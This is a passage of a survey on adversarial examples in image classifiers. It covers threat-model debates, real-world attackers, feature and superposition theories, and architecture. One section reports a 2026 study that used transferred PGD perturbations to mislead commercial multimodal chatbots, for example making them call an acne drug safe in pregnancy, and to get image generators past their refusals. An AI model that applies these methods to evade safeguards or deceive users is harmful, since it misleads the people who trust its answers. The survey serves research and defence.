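The first row most closely matches the standard rules, and Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing case of it. They looked for a product or service that somebody would want to attack and where the attack would fail if a person could see the change. Subtlety often helps an attacker escape blame or go undetected for longer. But an attacker who can't succeed with an invisible change can usually make a visible one or start from a different picture. Viewers of a pirated boxing match, for example, are on the attacker's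 side and will put up with odd cropping.

A norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Hardly anyone would notice if a white stroke on a black background moved by one pixel, but pixels along its edge would go from black to white, the largest possible change in the ℓ∞ norm. Images at the same ℓ2 distance from an original can look anywhere from nearly identical to badly spoiled. A network that resists every change within the budget may therefore still fail on changes that nobody would notice.

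### Road signs, glasses and easier attacks

Physical attacks were the most popular evidence that adversarial examples were dangerous. Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and others altered stop signs so that a classifier misread them through a camera. Mahmood Sharif and others made glasses that caused a face-recognition system to mistake the wearer for someone else. These experiments showed that the effect can survive printing and photography, so an attacker doesn't need access to the digital file. They are weaker evidence for the standard limit on perturbation size, because the alterations to the signs were easy to see. Those alterations count as small only in the ℓ0 norm, which is the number of pixels changed. The adversarial patch, a conspicuous picture that an attacker places in a scene, drops this limit.

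Gilmer and colleagues asked whether someone with the stated goal would choose these methods. Making a subtle adversarial stop sign takes expertise, and the sign may not fool the system in an actual car. Anyone can knock the sign over without expertise, and that works from every angle and in any light. Designers of self-driving cars already have to handle signs blown over by the wind and pedestrians wearing T-shirts with road signs on them. At a checkpoint with a guard, an impostor would prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which might also fool the guard, to glasses that fool only the computer. Other papers had proposed adversarial cheques that a bank's machine would read as larger amounts. But criminals can already forge cheques by ordinary means, and a teller who looks at an adversarial cheque will see that the amount is wrong.

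In the attack that takes the least effort, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Defences that lower accuracy on unaltered pictures make this easier. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group trained against PGD gets 12.7% of them wrong, compared with 4.8% for its ordinarily trained counterpart. By this measure, the defence made the network less secure, because an attacker choosing pictures at random would need about 8 tries on average to find an error, compared with about 21 for the ordinary network.

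They also tested the same group's MNIST network, which nobody had yet broken within its ℓ∞ budget. When they changed only the background of each picture, without limiting the size of the change, the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the picture at random also caused errors. It typically took six tries and required no knowledge of the network. People with no apparent training in the subject were similarly fooling "Not Hotdog", a phone app for detecting hot dogs in pictures, and posting the results on Twitter, including a picture of a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

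### The test as a toy game

Goodfellow accepted much of this criticism. In his 2018 lecture, he called the norm-bounded test a "toy game" for basic research and compared it to drosophila, the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. He said the test was not a model of real-world security.

On his account, researchers limit the size of the change so that they know the correct label for the changed picture, and the limit has little to do with invisibility. An attacker can submit any picture, so researchers would like to test a classifier on every possible picture, but somebody would have to label them all. A small enough change to a labelled picture should leave its label the same, so nobody has to label the new version. The limit should therefore be as large as possible without letting the attacker turn the picture into a picture of something else.

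Goodfellow used MNIST to illustrate why the choice of norm matters. He left out the 1s, many of which look like 7s, and found the closest pairs of different digits under several norms. In the ℓ2 norm, the closest pair was a 4 and a 9, at a distance of 2.83. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel leaves a 4 legible but has an ℓ2 length of 4.8. An ℓ2 budget large enough to include this noise would also let an attacker turn some 4s into 9s. In the ℓ∞ norm, the closest pair was 0.76 apart and the noise measured 0.3, so a budget of 0.3 includes the noise but is too small to turn one of these digits into another.

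This answers the complaint that norms don't match human vision, because on this view they don't have to. It also explains why the test attracted so many researchers. Anyone can run it without human judges, and two groups that use the same limit on perturbation size can compare their results if their attacks are strong enough. No comparable test existed for pictures that wouldn't make a security guard suspicious.

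Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about the test set attack, and their paper includes his dissent. They held that a classifier with more errors overall should be easier to attack. He replied that it matters more whether an attacker can find the errors, repeat them and use them against other models. FGSM produces a single altered copy of each picture, and together these copies fill no volume in the space of possible pictures. Yet most undefended networks misclassify nearly all of them, and an attacker knows exactly how to find them.

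He also proposed a way to decide whether a defence is worth its cost. Suppose a share $p$ of the pictures that a system receives come from an attacker. Its accuracy is then

$$(1-p)\cdot\text{clean accuracy} + p\cdot\text{robust accuracy}$$

For the CIFAR-10 network, training against PGD lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points and brought robust accuracy to at most 45.8%. If the ordinary network gets every attacked picture wrong, the defence raises overall accuracy when $p$, the share of pictures attacked, exceeds 7.9 / (7.9 + 45.8), or about 15%. Goodfellow gave a threshold of 7.1% for one ImageNet defence, while another was never the best choice at any $p$. A stronger attack could change these thresholds. The calculation also assumes that attackers stay within the perturbation budget, which is the assumption in dispute.

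### Whether resisting small changes is necessary

A natural defence of the standard rules is that resistance to small changes is necessary for security, even if it isn't sufficient. A change too small to affect a picture's content is one of the many changes that preserve it. An attacker with the longer list of options can do at least as much damage, so

$$\text{accuracy under any content-preserving change} \le \text{accuracy under small changes}$$

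Invisible changes to an image are a subset of the changes that preserve its content, so a network that fails a test limited to invisible changes also fails one that allows any content-preserving change. Gilmer and colleagues accept this premise, since they describe invisible changes as the extreme end of the content-preserving ones.

The argument is sound for a classifier that has to withstand an attacker with full knowledge. It applies less to a whole system, which may be safe even if its classifier isn't. A car that slows down at every junction doesn't depend on reading the sign, and a voice assistant can announce each command it receives so that the owner notices a strange one. The argument also doesn't show that small changes are the right place to start. Gilmer and colleagues would begin with crude attackers who add random lines or noise, because a system that can't stop them won't stop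 an expert with the same freedom.

None of this affects the scientific reason for studying small changes. The December 2013 paper did not present its discovery as a security problem. Serban, Poll and Visser wrote in *Adversarial Examples* (2018) that the discovery matters because an attacker might exploit it and because it suggests that networks are not robust, and the second reason holds even if nobody ever attacks. Gilmer and colleagues recommended that researchers present defences against small changes as contributions to machine learning rather than to security. Goodfellow added that such basic research might later help security too.

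One of their criticisms does apply to basic research. The inventors of the toy game had hoped that its solutions would carry over to other problems, just as much of what biologists learn from fruit flies also holds for other animals. But by 2018 the best solutions were networks trained directly on the test's own kind of perturbation, and these seemed to give little protection against other kinds.

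### How attackers behave

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked at what attackers had done, whereas Gilmer's group had argued from what a sensible attacker would do. The team came from universities and companies, including Meta and the antivirus maker Norton. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients.

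A security company then gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from a working detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. The detector uses deep learning to compare a page's appearance with those of known brands. In July 2022, it could not classify some 9,000 pages with confidence, so experts had to check them by hand. They reported that the vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. They examined a small subset of the rest and found simple tricks that had been known for decades.

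PromptRiskDB, an online database of AI attacks, lists such tricks in an entry that appears to describe the same pages. The most common were a company name in a different style (25 cases), a blurred logo (23) and cropping (20). According to the entry, the tricks did not fool other parts of the detection system.

This sample may have missed the attacks it was meant to find. It contained pages about which the detector was uncertain, but a good gradient attack makes a detector confidently wrong, so a page made that way would never have reached the experts. Biggio's group had pushed its samples far past the boundary in 2013 to cause such confident errors. Apruzzese and colleagues were careful about their title's claim and ended their conference talk with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Their poster called for forensic methods for determining whether somebody had used a gradient.

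Their description of Facebook's spam detector gives another reason why laboratory attacks may fail in practice. The detector has four layers, and the first ones block attacks at scale, such as a stream of test messages from one sender. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The result is not immediate, and spammers may not know that an automated system has classified them. An attack like AutoAttack's query-based component, which sends up to 5,000 versions of one picture, would have trouble reaching the last layer.

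Attackers also have to consider their own time, which researchers rarely count. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

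A much larger study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025), found the same kinds of trick. It collected 451,514 real phishing pages reported between 2021 and 2023 and ran them through detectors from the research literature. Six of the detectors missed, on average, 38.6% of the pages that imitated brands they had learned. Some pages had no logo, others had one in a new colour, and one wrote "facebook" in capitals. Ji and colleagues also altered logos themselves, and found that both visible changes and small computed ones could seriously weaken the detectors that rely on logos. The computed attack therefore works, but phishers can often evade detection with a visible change such as a different font. The detectors were retrained research models, so commercial products may do better or worse.

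*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, found cases of both evasion and poisoning attacks on learning systems, though fewer than ordinary security incidents. Evidence is missing for malicious attacks that use gradients. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, mostly from a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some, academics had attacked real products without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (February 2025) still noted a "striking absence of documented cases" in which malicious attackers had done harm with gradient-based examples.

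### Altered pictures and chatbots that can see

By 2026 people were asking chatbots whether a news photograph was real or which watch to buy. Gilmer's group had not considered this situation, in which a person and a model look at the same picture and the person trusts the model's account of it. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, tested what happens when somebody has altered the picture. They ran ordinary PGD on public CLIP models, with a budget of 8 grey levels in most tests, and relied on transfer to fool commercial systems whose weights they couldn't see.

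| Intended effect of the altered picture | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The model calls a photograph of a real historical event fake | 37.5% to 100%, six models |
| The model fails to recognise a public figure | 84% to 96%, four models |
| The model names a particular wrong person | 22% to 54%, four models |
| An image generator edits an explicit picture that it had refused | 70% to 100%, three models |
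| An image generator edits a picture of a public figure despite a ban | 86%, one model |

On the historical photographs, Claude Opus 4.6 was fooled least often and a Gemini 3 image model most often. GPT 5.4 was fooled 67.5% of the time. These rates come from only eight photographs, with five answers per model for each. Zhang and colleagues left the GPT and Claude models, which refuse to identify people, out of the tests on public figures. In a shopping test, every model preferred a $440 watch to a $50 one, then switched after the researchers altered the picture of the cheaper watch.

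In the most worrying example, the picture showed a box of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Five of the six models answered in all five attempts that the drug was safe to take during pregnancy, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a warning. This test needed four times the usual budget because the models could read the name on the box.

Text caused other failures too. When the researchers altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, no model was fooled. Altering the whole screenshot fooled some models, but not when the user asked what the article said about the person. Long answers sometimes revealed the attack by naming the thing the model had falsely detected. The alterations were often faintly visible in sharp pictures.

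This comes closer than any earlier case to the example that Gilmer's group couldn't find. An obviously altered picture would give the user reason to doubt the answer, so subtlety is part of the attack. It still doesn't fit the standard rules, because the attacker chooses the starting picture, can test several versions in private, and can succeed even if some users notice, as long as others believe the answer. Some of these goals may also be easier to achieve by other means, such as faking a screenshot of a chatbot's reply, although that wouldn't fool people who ask the chatbot themselves.

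Zhang and colleagues attacked real products, but they did so as researchers, and they described attacks in the wild as something that might still happen. Their results still weaken the argument that nobody would bother, because the method was old, the models it needs are free to download, and a dishonest seller has an obvious motive. In February 2026 they reported the problem to xAI, whose chatbot Grok answers questions publicly on the social network X, and received no reply. They expect models to stay vulnerable in the near future and suggest protecting the surrounding system instead, for example by having a model describe the image before it gives a verdict. A user who reads "this prenatal supplement is safe" next to a picture of an acne drug might then notice the mistake.

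## From 2018: what adversarial examples reveal about networks and their architecture

Adversarial examples are evidence about what a network has learned, whether or not anyone uses them to attack a real system. Szegedy's team treated them that way in December 2013, and a group at MIT that included Mądry did so again from 2018. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that networks misclassify altered pictures because they rely on patterns that predict the right label but that people don't notice. If so, the errors come from the data as well as the network.

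### Useful patterns that break easily

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They scale it to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho > 0$$

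It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ that the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. If a feature is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights $w$, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of $\varepsilon$ can lower $y \cdot f(x)$ by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. If this reduction is 0.2, a feature whose average was 0.5 falls to 0.3 and still helps, but one whose average was 0.1 falls to −0.1 and favours the wrong class. Ordinary training uses both features because both lower the loss on unaltered images.

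To find out whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove them from CIFAR-10. They recorded how the last layer before the output of an adversarially trained network responded to each training picture. They then adjusted the pixels of a different, randomly chosen picture by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same responses, and gave the result the first picture's label. The new picture should contain the features that the robust network uses, while anything left over from the random picture is unrelated to the label.

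A new network, trained on these pictures in the ordinary way, classified normal test images well and kept a good part of its accuracy under attack. When the group repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one, the resulting network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

### A training set with wrong labels

The second experiment kept the fragile features and made the visible ones useless. A targeted attack with a small budget altered every picture in the training set until an ordinary network assigned it to a different, chosen class. For example, a picture of a dog altered to be classified as a cat was labeled "cat", although it still looked like a dog. A new network was trained on the altered pictures with their new labels, then tested on normal images with their correct labels.

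Ilyas and colleagues drew the new label at random for each picture in one version and used a fixed rule in the other. The rule changed, for example, every "dog" label to "cat" and every "bird" label to "dog". The table gives the accuracy on unaltered test images for CIFAR-10 and for Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
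|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% is the most surprising figure because, under the fixed rule, each visible class is always paired with the same wrong label. A network that learned to answer "cat" whenever it detected a dog's shape would get nearly every normal image wrong. In the example, only the tiny changes that the attack made to the pictures of birds connect real dogs with the label "dog". Since the new network often classified normal images correctly, these changes must have contained patterns that normal images of the target class also have.

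The result may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If two networks learn the same fragile patterns from similar data, a change that exploits them in one will often work on the other. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a fixed-rule set they had made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from this set.

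### Objections and replies

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with replies. In one, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the attack had also added faint traces of ordinary, robust features to the images. He trained a new linear classifier on the altered images using only ten features taken from a robust linear classifier. With random labels, it reached 23.5% on normal CIFAR-10 images, so robust features explain part of the 63.3%. (Goh compared his 23.5% with 88%, which matches the result for Restricted ImageNet.) With labels assigned by the fixed rule, it reached 6.8%, worse than guessing, and he concluded that the fixed-rule result stands. The MIT group replied that they had designed the fixed-rule version to deal with this problem.

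Preetum Nakkiran, then at Harvard and OpenAI, made a more basic objection. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that contain no useful patterns. He trained one ResNet-18 as the target and ten more as a reference group. His attack lowers the target's loss for the wrong label and, at the same time, lowers the reference group's average loss for the right label:

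$$L(f, x, y_{\text{wrong}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y_{\text{right}})\big]$$

With a budget of 8 grey levels, this attack fooled the target 98.6% of the time, about as often as ordinary PGD. On a freshly trained network, PGD's examples still worked 52.1% of the time, but Nakkiran's worked only 0.8%. He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with his own examples. The new network got only 2.5% of normal images right and gave 75.9% of them the label that the wrong rule predicts, so it had learned from the visible content alone.

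Nakkiran also showed that adversarial examples can arise even when the data contain no fragile patterns. His "adversarial squares" are all-black or all-white images with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule separates the two classes perfectly even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. But when he trained a ResNet-18 until it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to change its output on almost all test images. When he stopped training early, the network was robust.

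The MIT group, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), answered the comments together in *Discussion and Author Responses*. They agreed that some adversarial examples are bugs and said they had not meant to claim that "adversarial examples cannot be bugs". They argued that fixing the bugs won't be enough, since networks will still pick up fragile patterns that help on normal images. They added that Nakkiran's examples fit the proposed link between useful patterns and transfer, because his examples neither contained useful patterns nor transferred.

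This is a good defence of a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. How much networks prefer the fragile patterns also depends on the set-up. Engstrom and colleagues replied that networks trained on the fixed-rule set follow the fragile patterns more than the visible content. But in Nakkiran's repetition with ordinary PGD and a budget of 8 grey levels, the visible content had more influence. The new network gave 23.7% of normal images the right label and 40.4% the label that the wrong rule predicts. With an ℓ2 budget, the order reversed, and the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%.

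Eric Wallace suggested in another comment that the second network was simply copying the first, which is called distillation. The group answered that the second network could not be copying weights, because their results held when the two networks had different architectures. They added that if it was copying features, that was what their own hypothesis described.

Critics also questioned the definition of a non-robust feature. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) and the replies discuss how the definition admits a feature that merely adds a useless fragile pattern to a useful robust one. The fixed-rule experiment is evidence against this possibility, because an attack on such a feature would flip only the useless part, and the new network would learn the useful part with the wrong label. Nakkiran thought the definition was empty because it implies that every dataset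 has non-robust features.

People may also recognize more of what networks detect than the argument assumes. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper on the debate, describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images. They did better than chance on most of the images.

### A task in which robustness costs accuracy

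If fragile patterns help on normal images, a network that gives them up should become less accurate. The same group had proved this for an invented task a year earlier, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). Each input has a label $y$, either +1 or −1 with equal probability, one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

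Let $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ is right 95% of the time. Each weak feature is almost pure noise, with a mean of 0.03 in the right direction and a standard deviation of 1. But the average of all 10,000 has the same mean and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can change every value by up to 0.06, which is $2\eta$, can shift each weak feature by that amount and move their average from 0.03 on the right side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side. A classifier that relies on this average is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature, which is +1 or −1, hardly changes.

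Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can escape this conflict. If its accuracy on unaltered inputs is at least $1 - \delta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%. The strong feature points the wrong way in 5% of inputs. To keep its total error at 1%, the classifier must get at least four fifths of these right, which it can do only by following the weak features over the strong one. After the attack, the other 95% of inputs look exactly like such cases from the opposite class, so the classifier again follows the weak features, which now point to the wrong class.

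Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task in which no classifier can be both robust and very accurate, however much data it is trained on. Nobody has proved that the same is true of photographs. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar task in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training still fails to find it. When Tsipras and colleagues used only a small part of the training data, adversarial training raised accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, but it began to lower accuracy as they added more data.

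### Texture and shape

Networks rely partly on features that people can see but give less weight to. Zeiler and Fergus had seen dog faces and whole objects in the higher layers of their network, and many researchers concluded that networks recognise objects by their shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this by making pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

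They used style transfer, a method that repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make 1,280 such images. One has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Volunteers saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to choose one of 16 categories. Four networks classified the same images. The table includes only answers that matched the shape or the texture.

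| Observer | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Geirhos and colleagues had also tried silhouettes and line drawings, on which networks did much worse than people. Those results were weaker evidence than the mixed images, because networks do badly on any kind of image they weren't trained on. The mixed images look more like photographs, and the researchers made them only from objects and textures that all four networks recognised separately. Many of the mixed images were still hard for both people and networks, and the table leaves out answers that matched neither category.

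The preference for texture came largely from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. It chose the shape over the texture 81% of the time. The architecture was unchanged, so it had always been capable of using shape, but training on the original ImageNet did little to encourage this. A network that can only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain most shapes, still has a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% on ImageNet, compared with 10.0% on the repainted version.

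The network trained on repainted pictures also handled almost every kind of image damage tested better, except blur. But these were fixed distortions, not attacks. Elephant skin also doesn't count as a non-robust feature in the MIT group's sense, because an invisible change to a picture can't remove it.

### More features than units

These experiments compare a network's inputs with its outputs. The December 2013 paper had also looked inside the network and found that random mixtures of units seemed as meaningful as single units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and others, offers an explanation that fits that finding. Here a feature means something that a layer represents, which is narrower than the MIT group's meaning. A layer can store more features than it has units if each feature gets its own direction in the space of the units' responses and the directions overlap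 slightly. Elhage's group calls this superposition. For example, two units can store five features if the features' directions point to the corners of a pentagon. The overlap does little harm as long as most features are absent from any given input.

Their toy network squeezes a long list of numbers $x$, most of them zero, into a smaller number of units and then tries to rebuild the list:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

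ReLU is the rectifier, and $W$ and $b$ are learned. Without superposition, the first row of $W^\top W$ is $(1, 0, 0, 0, \dots)$, so the first output depends only on the first input. With superposition, the row is more like $(1, \epsilon, -\epsilon, \epsilon, \dots)$, so every other input also affects the first output.

An attacker can use these leaks by aligning many small changes so that their effects add up, as in the linearity argument of 2014. Suppose there are 100 features and each leak has a size of 0.2. Changing the other 99 inputs by 0.02 each, with the right signs, moves the first output by 99 × 0.2 × 0.02, or about 0.4 before the rectifier. This change has an ℓ2 length of about 0.2, and a change of the same length to the first input alone would have moved the output by only 0.2.

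In these toy networks, vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed. Elhage's group was reluctant to guess how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, but Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggested in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that it might be the main cause. They confirmed that more superposition made toy networks more vulnerable, and found that adversarial training reduced superposition.

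Nobody can count the features in a real network directly, so Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds a layer's responses from a few entries at a time. They applied this method to ResNet-18s with different degrees of adversarial training on ImageNet. The autoencoder rebuilt responses better for more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. In the network's last stage, images altered with PGD activated 2.8 times as many dictionary entries as clean images. Gorton and Lewis acknowledged that they could not change superposition in a real network to test whether its robustness would change.

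A different measurement gave a less tidy result. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also trained sparse autoencoders, but they computed each entry's share $p_i$ of the total activation and from it an effective number of features:

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Four entries with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one entry has 97% of the activation and three others have 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of units gives the degree of superposition. Bereska and colleagues found that when the task was simple and the network had capacity to spare, adversarial training could increase superposition while making the network more robust. With hard tasks or small networks, the number of features fell. Superposition can't be the whole explanation, since a network can gain robustness and superposition together.

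Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made the most precise predictions. They forced superposition by giving networks fewer units than classes in the layer just before the output, and derived the best attack from the overlaps between the classes' directions. In small linear networks, the changes PGD found were nearly identical to the predicted ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the networks had as many units as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. The overlaps also explained how often attacks transferred between networks. Attacks transferred 5% of the time when the training data let each network arrange the classes in any order, and 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced every network into the same arrangement.

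The theory's predictions were less reliable on photographs. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10. A transformer cuts the picture into patches and computes how much each patch draws on the others, while a convolutional filter combines only neighbouring pixels. When a narrow layer had two units for the ten classes, the overlaps predicted how an attack would affect the classes it wasn't aimed at, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten units, the correlation was 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. In networks without a narrow layer, strong weight decay raised the correlation to 0.79 because it confined their responses to a few dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues concluded that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

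Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect this work with the MIT group's theory. He gave toy networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak ones. This matches the theory, but the set-up nearly guaranteed it, because the attacker could make changes with a length of about 1, enough to overwrite any weak feature several times over, since these never exceeded 0.2.

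### What architecture contributes

In the MIT group's first experiment, an ordinary ResNet became fairly robust after standard training on the right images. Engstrom and colleagues therefore argued that no common component, such as the ResNet design itself, makes networks vulnerable on every dataset. They left open whether some architectures learn fragile patterns more readily than others.

Among ordinarily trained networks, the more accurate designs tended to be easier to attack. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and fitted a curve to the size of the ℓ∞ change that an attack needed:

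$$\text{distance} = \big[4.3 \ln(1 - \text{accuracy}) + 8.5\big] \times 10^{-2}$$

By this formula, a rise in accuracy from 57% to 80% cuts the distance from 0.049 to 0.016. One explanation in the paper is that telling similar dog breeds apart requires sensitivity to small details, which an attacker can exploit.

Adversarial training seems to reverse the pattern. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) list four ImageNet networks, all trained against three-step PGD with a budget of 4 grey levels. The figures come from the same 1,000 test pictures.

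| Network | Type | Weights | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B | Transformer | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L make the fairest comparison, since they are almost the same size and had broadly similar training. Swin-L, the transformer, leads by 2.2 points, or 22 pictures out of 1,000, which could easily be chance. The two convolutional networks, ConvNeXt-L and ResNet-101, are 18 points apart. ConvNeXt-L has a newer design, but it is also more than four times as large and was trained for longer on more varied pictures, so the table doesn't show which of these differences caused the gap. In 2021, Yutong Bai and others similarly found that convolutional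 networks could withstand small perturbations as well as transformers did if they were trained with the transformers' recipe.

Smaller design choices can matter more than the choice between convolution and transformer. In 2020 Cihang Xie and others replaced the rectifier, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1, with smooth functions during adversarial training. This gave the attack and the weight updates better gradients and raised a ResNet-50's robust accuracy on ImageNet from 33.0% to 42.3%. Mądry's group had found in 2017 that small networks could fail completely under adversarial training, but in 2021 Hanxun Huang and others found that extra width and depth don't always help, and that reducing the capacity of a network's last group of layers could even make it more robust.

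### Whether robust networks categorise as people do

If adversarial training removes patterns that people can't see, the patterns that remain should be closer to the ones people use. Tsipras and colleagues found some support for this. In robust networks, the gradient with respect to the input highlights parts of a picture that make sense to a person, while in ordinary networks it looks much more like noise. Tal Golan and others made images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 classes on which a robust and an ordinary network disagreed, and people's answers tended to match the robust network's.

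Golan also worked on the study by Reznik and colleagues, which looked for pictures that robust networks classify differently. The researchers tested the four networks in the table above in pairs, using two classes at a time, such as "lion" and "race car". An evolutionary algorithm searched the inputs of an image generator for a picture that one network confidently put in the first class and the other in the second. Because the generator had learned from ImageNet, the pictures contained object-like forms and not just static. Six pairs of networks, 56 ordered pairs of classes and three pictures for each combination gave 1,008 pictures.

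Sixty people each judged 168 of the pictures, choosing between the two classes and rating their confidence, so that every picture got ten judgements. Each network matched people's choices on the pictures made with it between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority view of the other nine people predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed, the networks matched their choice no more often than chance.

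The networks' scores average about 50% because whenever two networks disagree and a person must choose between their answers, exactly one network matches the person. The individual scores are more informative, because they show that no network did clearly better than the others. If one network had drawn its boundaries where people do, it would have matched them in most of its comparisons. In the researchers' simulations of that case, it matched people 85.5% to 87.9% of the time. In the real comparisons, each network matched people between 42.1% and 57.9% of the time.

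Pictures made with other networks give a fairer estimate of the usual gap between networks and people. On those pictures, the four networks matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also tested another 17 robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people measurably more often.

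ResNet-101, the least robust of the four, matched people more often than either transformer did on pictures made with other networks. When Reznik and colleagues took confidence into account, both convolutional networks came closer to people than either transformer did. They don't attribute this to architecture, because the networks also differed in training and the study included only one trained copy of each. They didn't test ordinarily trained networks, so the study doesn't measure whether adversarial training brought these networks closer to people.

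## 2014 to 2026: the size and organisation of the field

An automatic list of adversarial-example papers gathered 226 for August 2026, including Elimadi's paper on superposition. A group at Waseda University in Tokyo runs the list, which continues an older one by Nicholas Carlini. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, Carlini's list stopped in September 2025 with 13,697 entries, all from arXiv, the free server where most people in this field post their papers. The Waseda list had added 2,806 more by 1 September 2026.

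### What the lists count

In a reading list for newcomers that he last updated in November 2019, Carlini (2018) wrote that his full list had more than 1,000 papers. If the full list had about 1,000 papers at that date, it grew by about 180 a month until it stopped. The list that continues it has grown by about 240 a month. These averages cover long periods, so they don't show whether growth jumped or paused in any particular year.

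The continuation uses a classifier that learned from Carlini's entries. It weights each word $w$ in a paper $d$ by a standard formula called TF-IDF:

$$\text{weight}(w, d) = (\text{count of } w \text{ in } d) \times \log\frac{N}{N_w}$$

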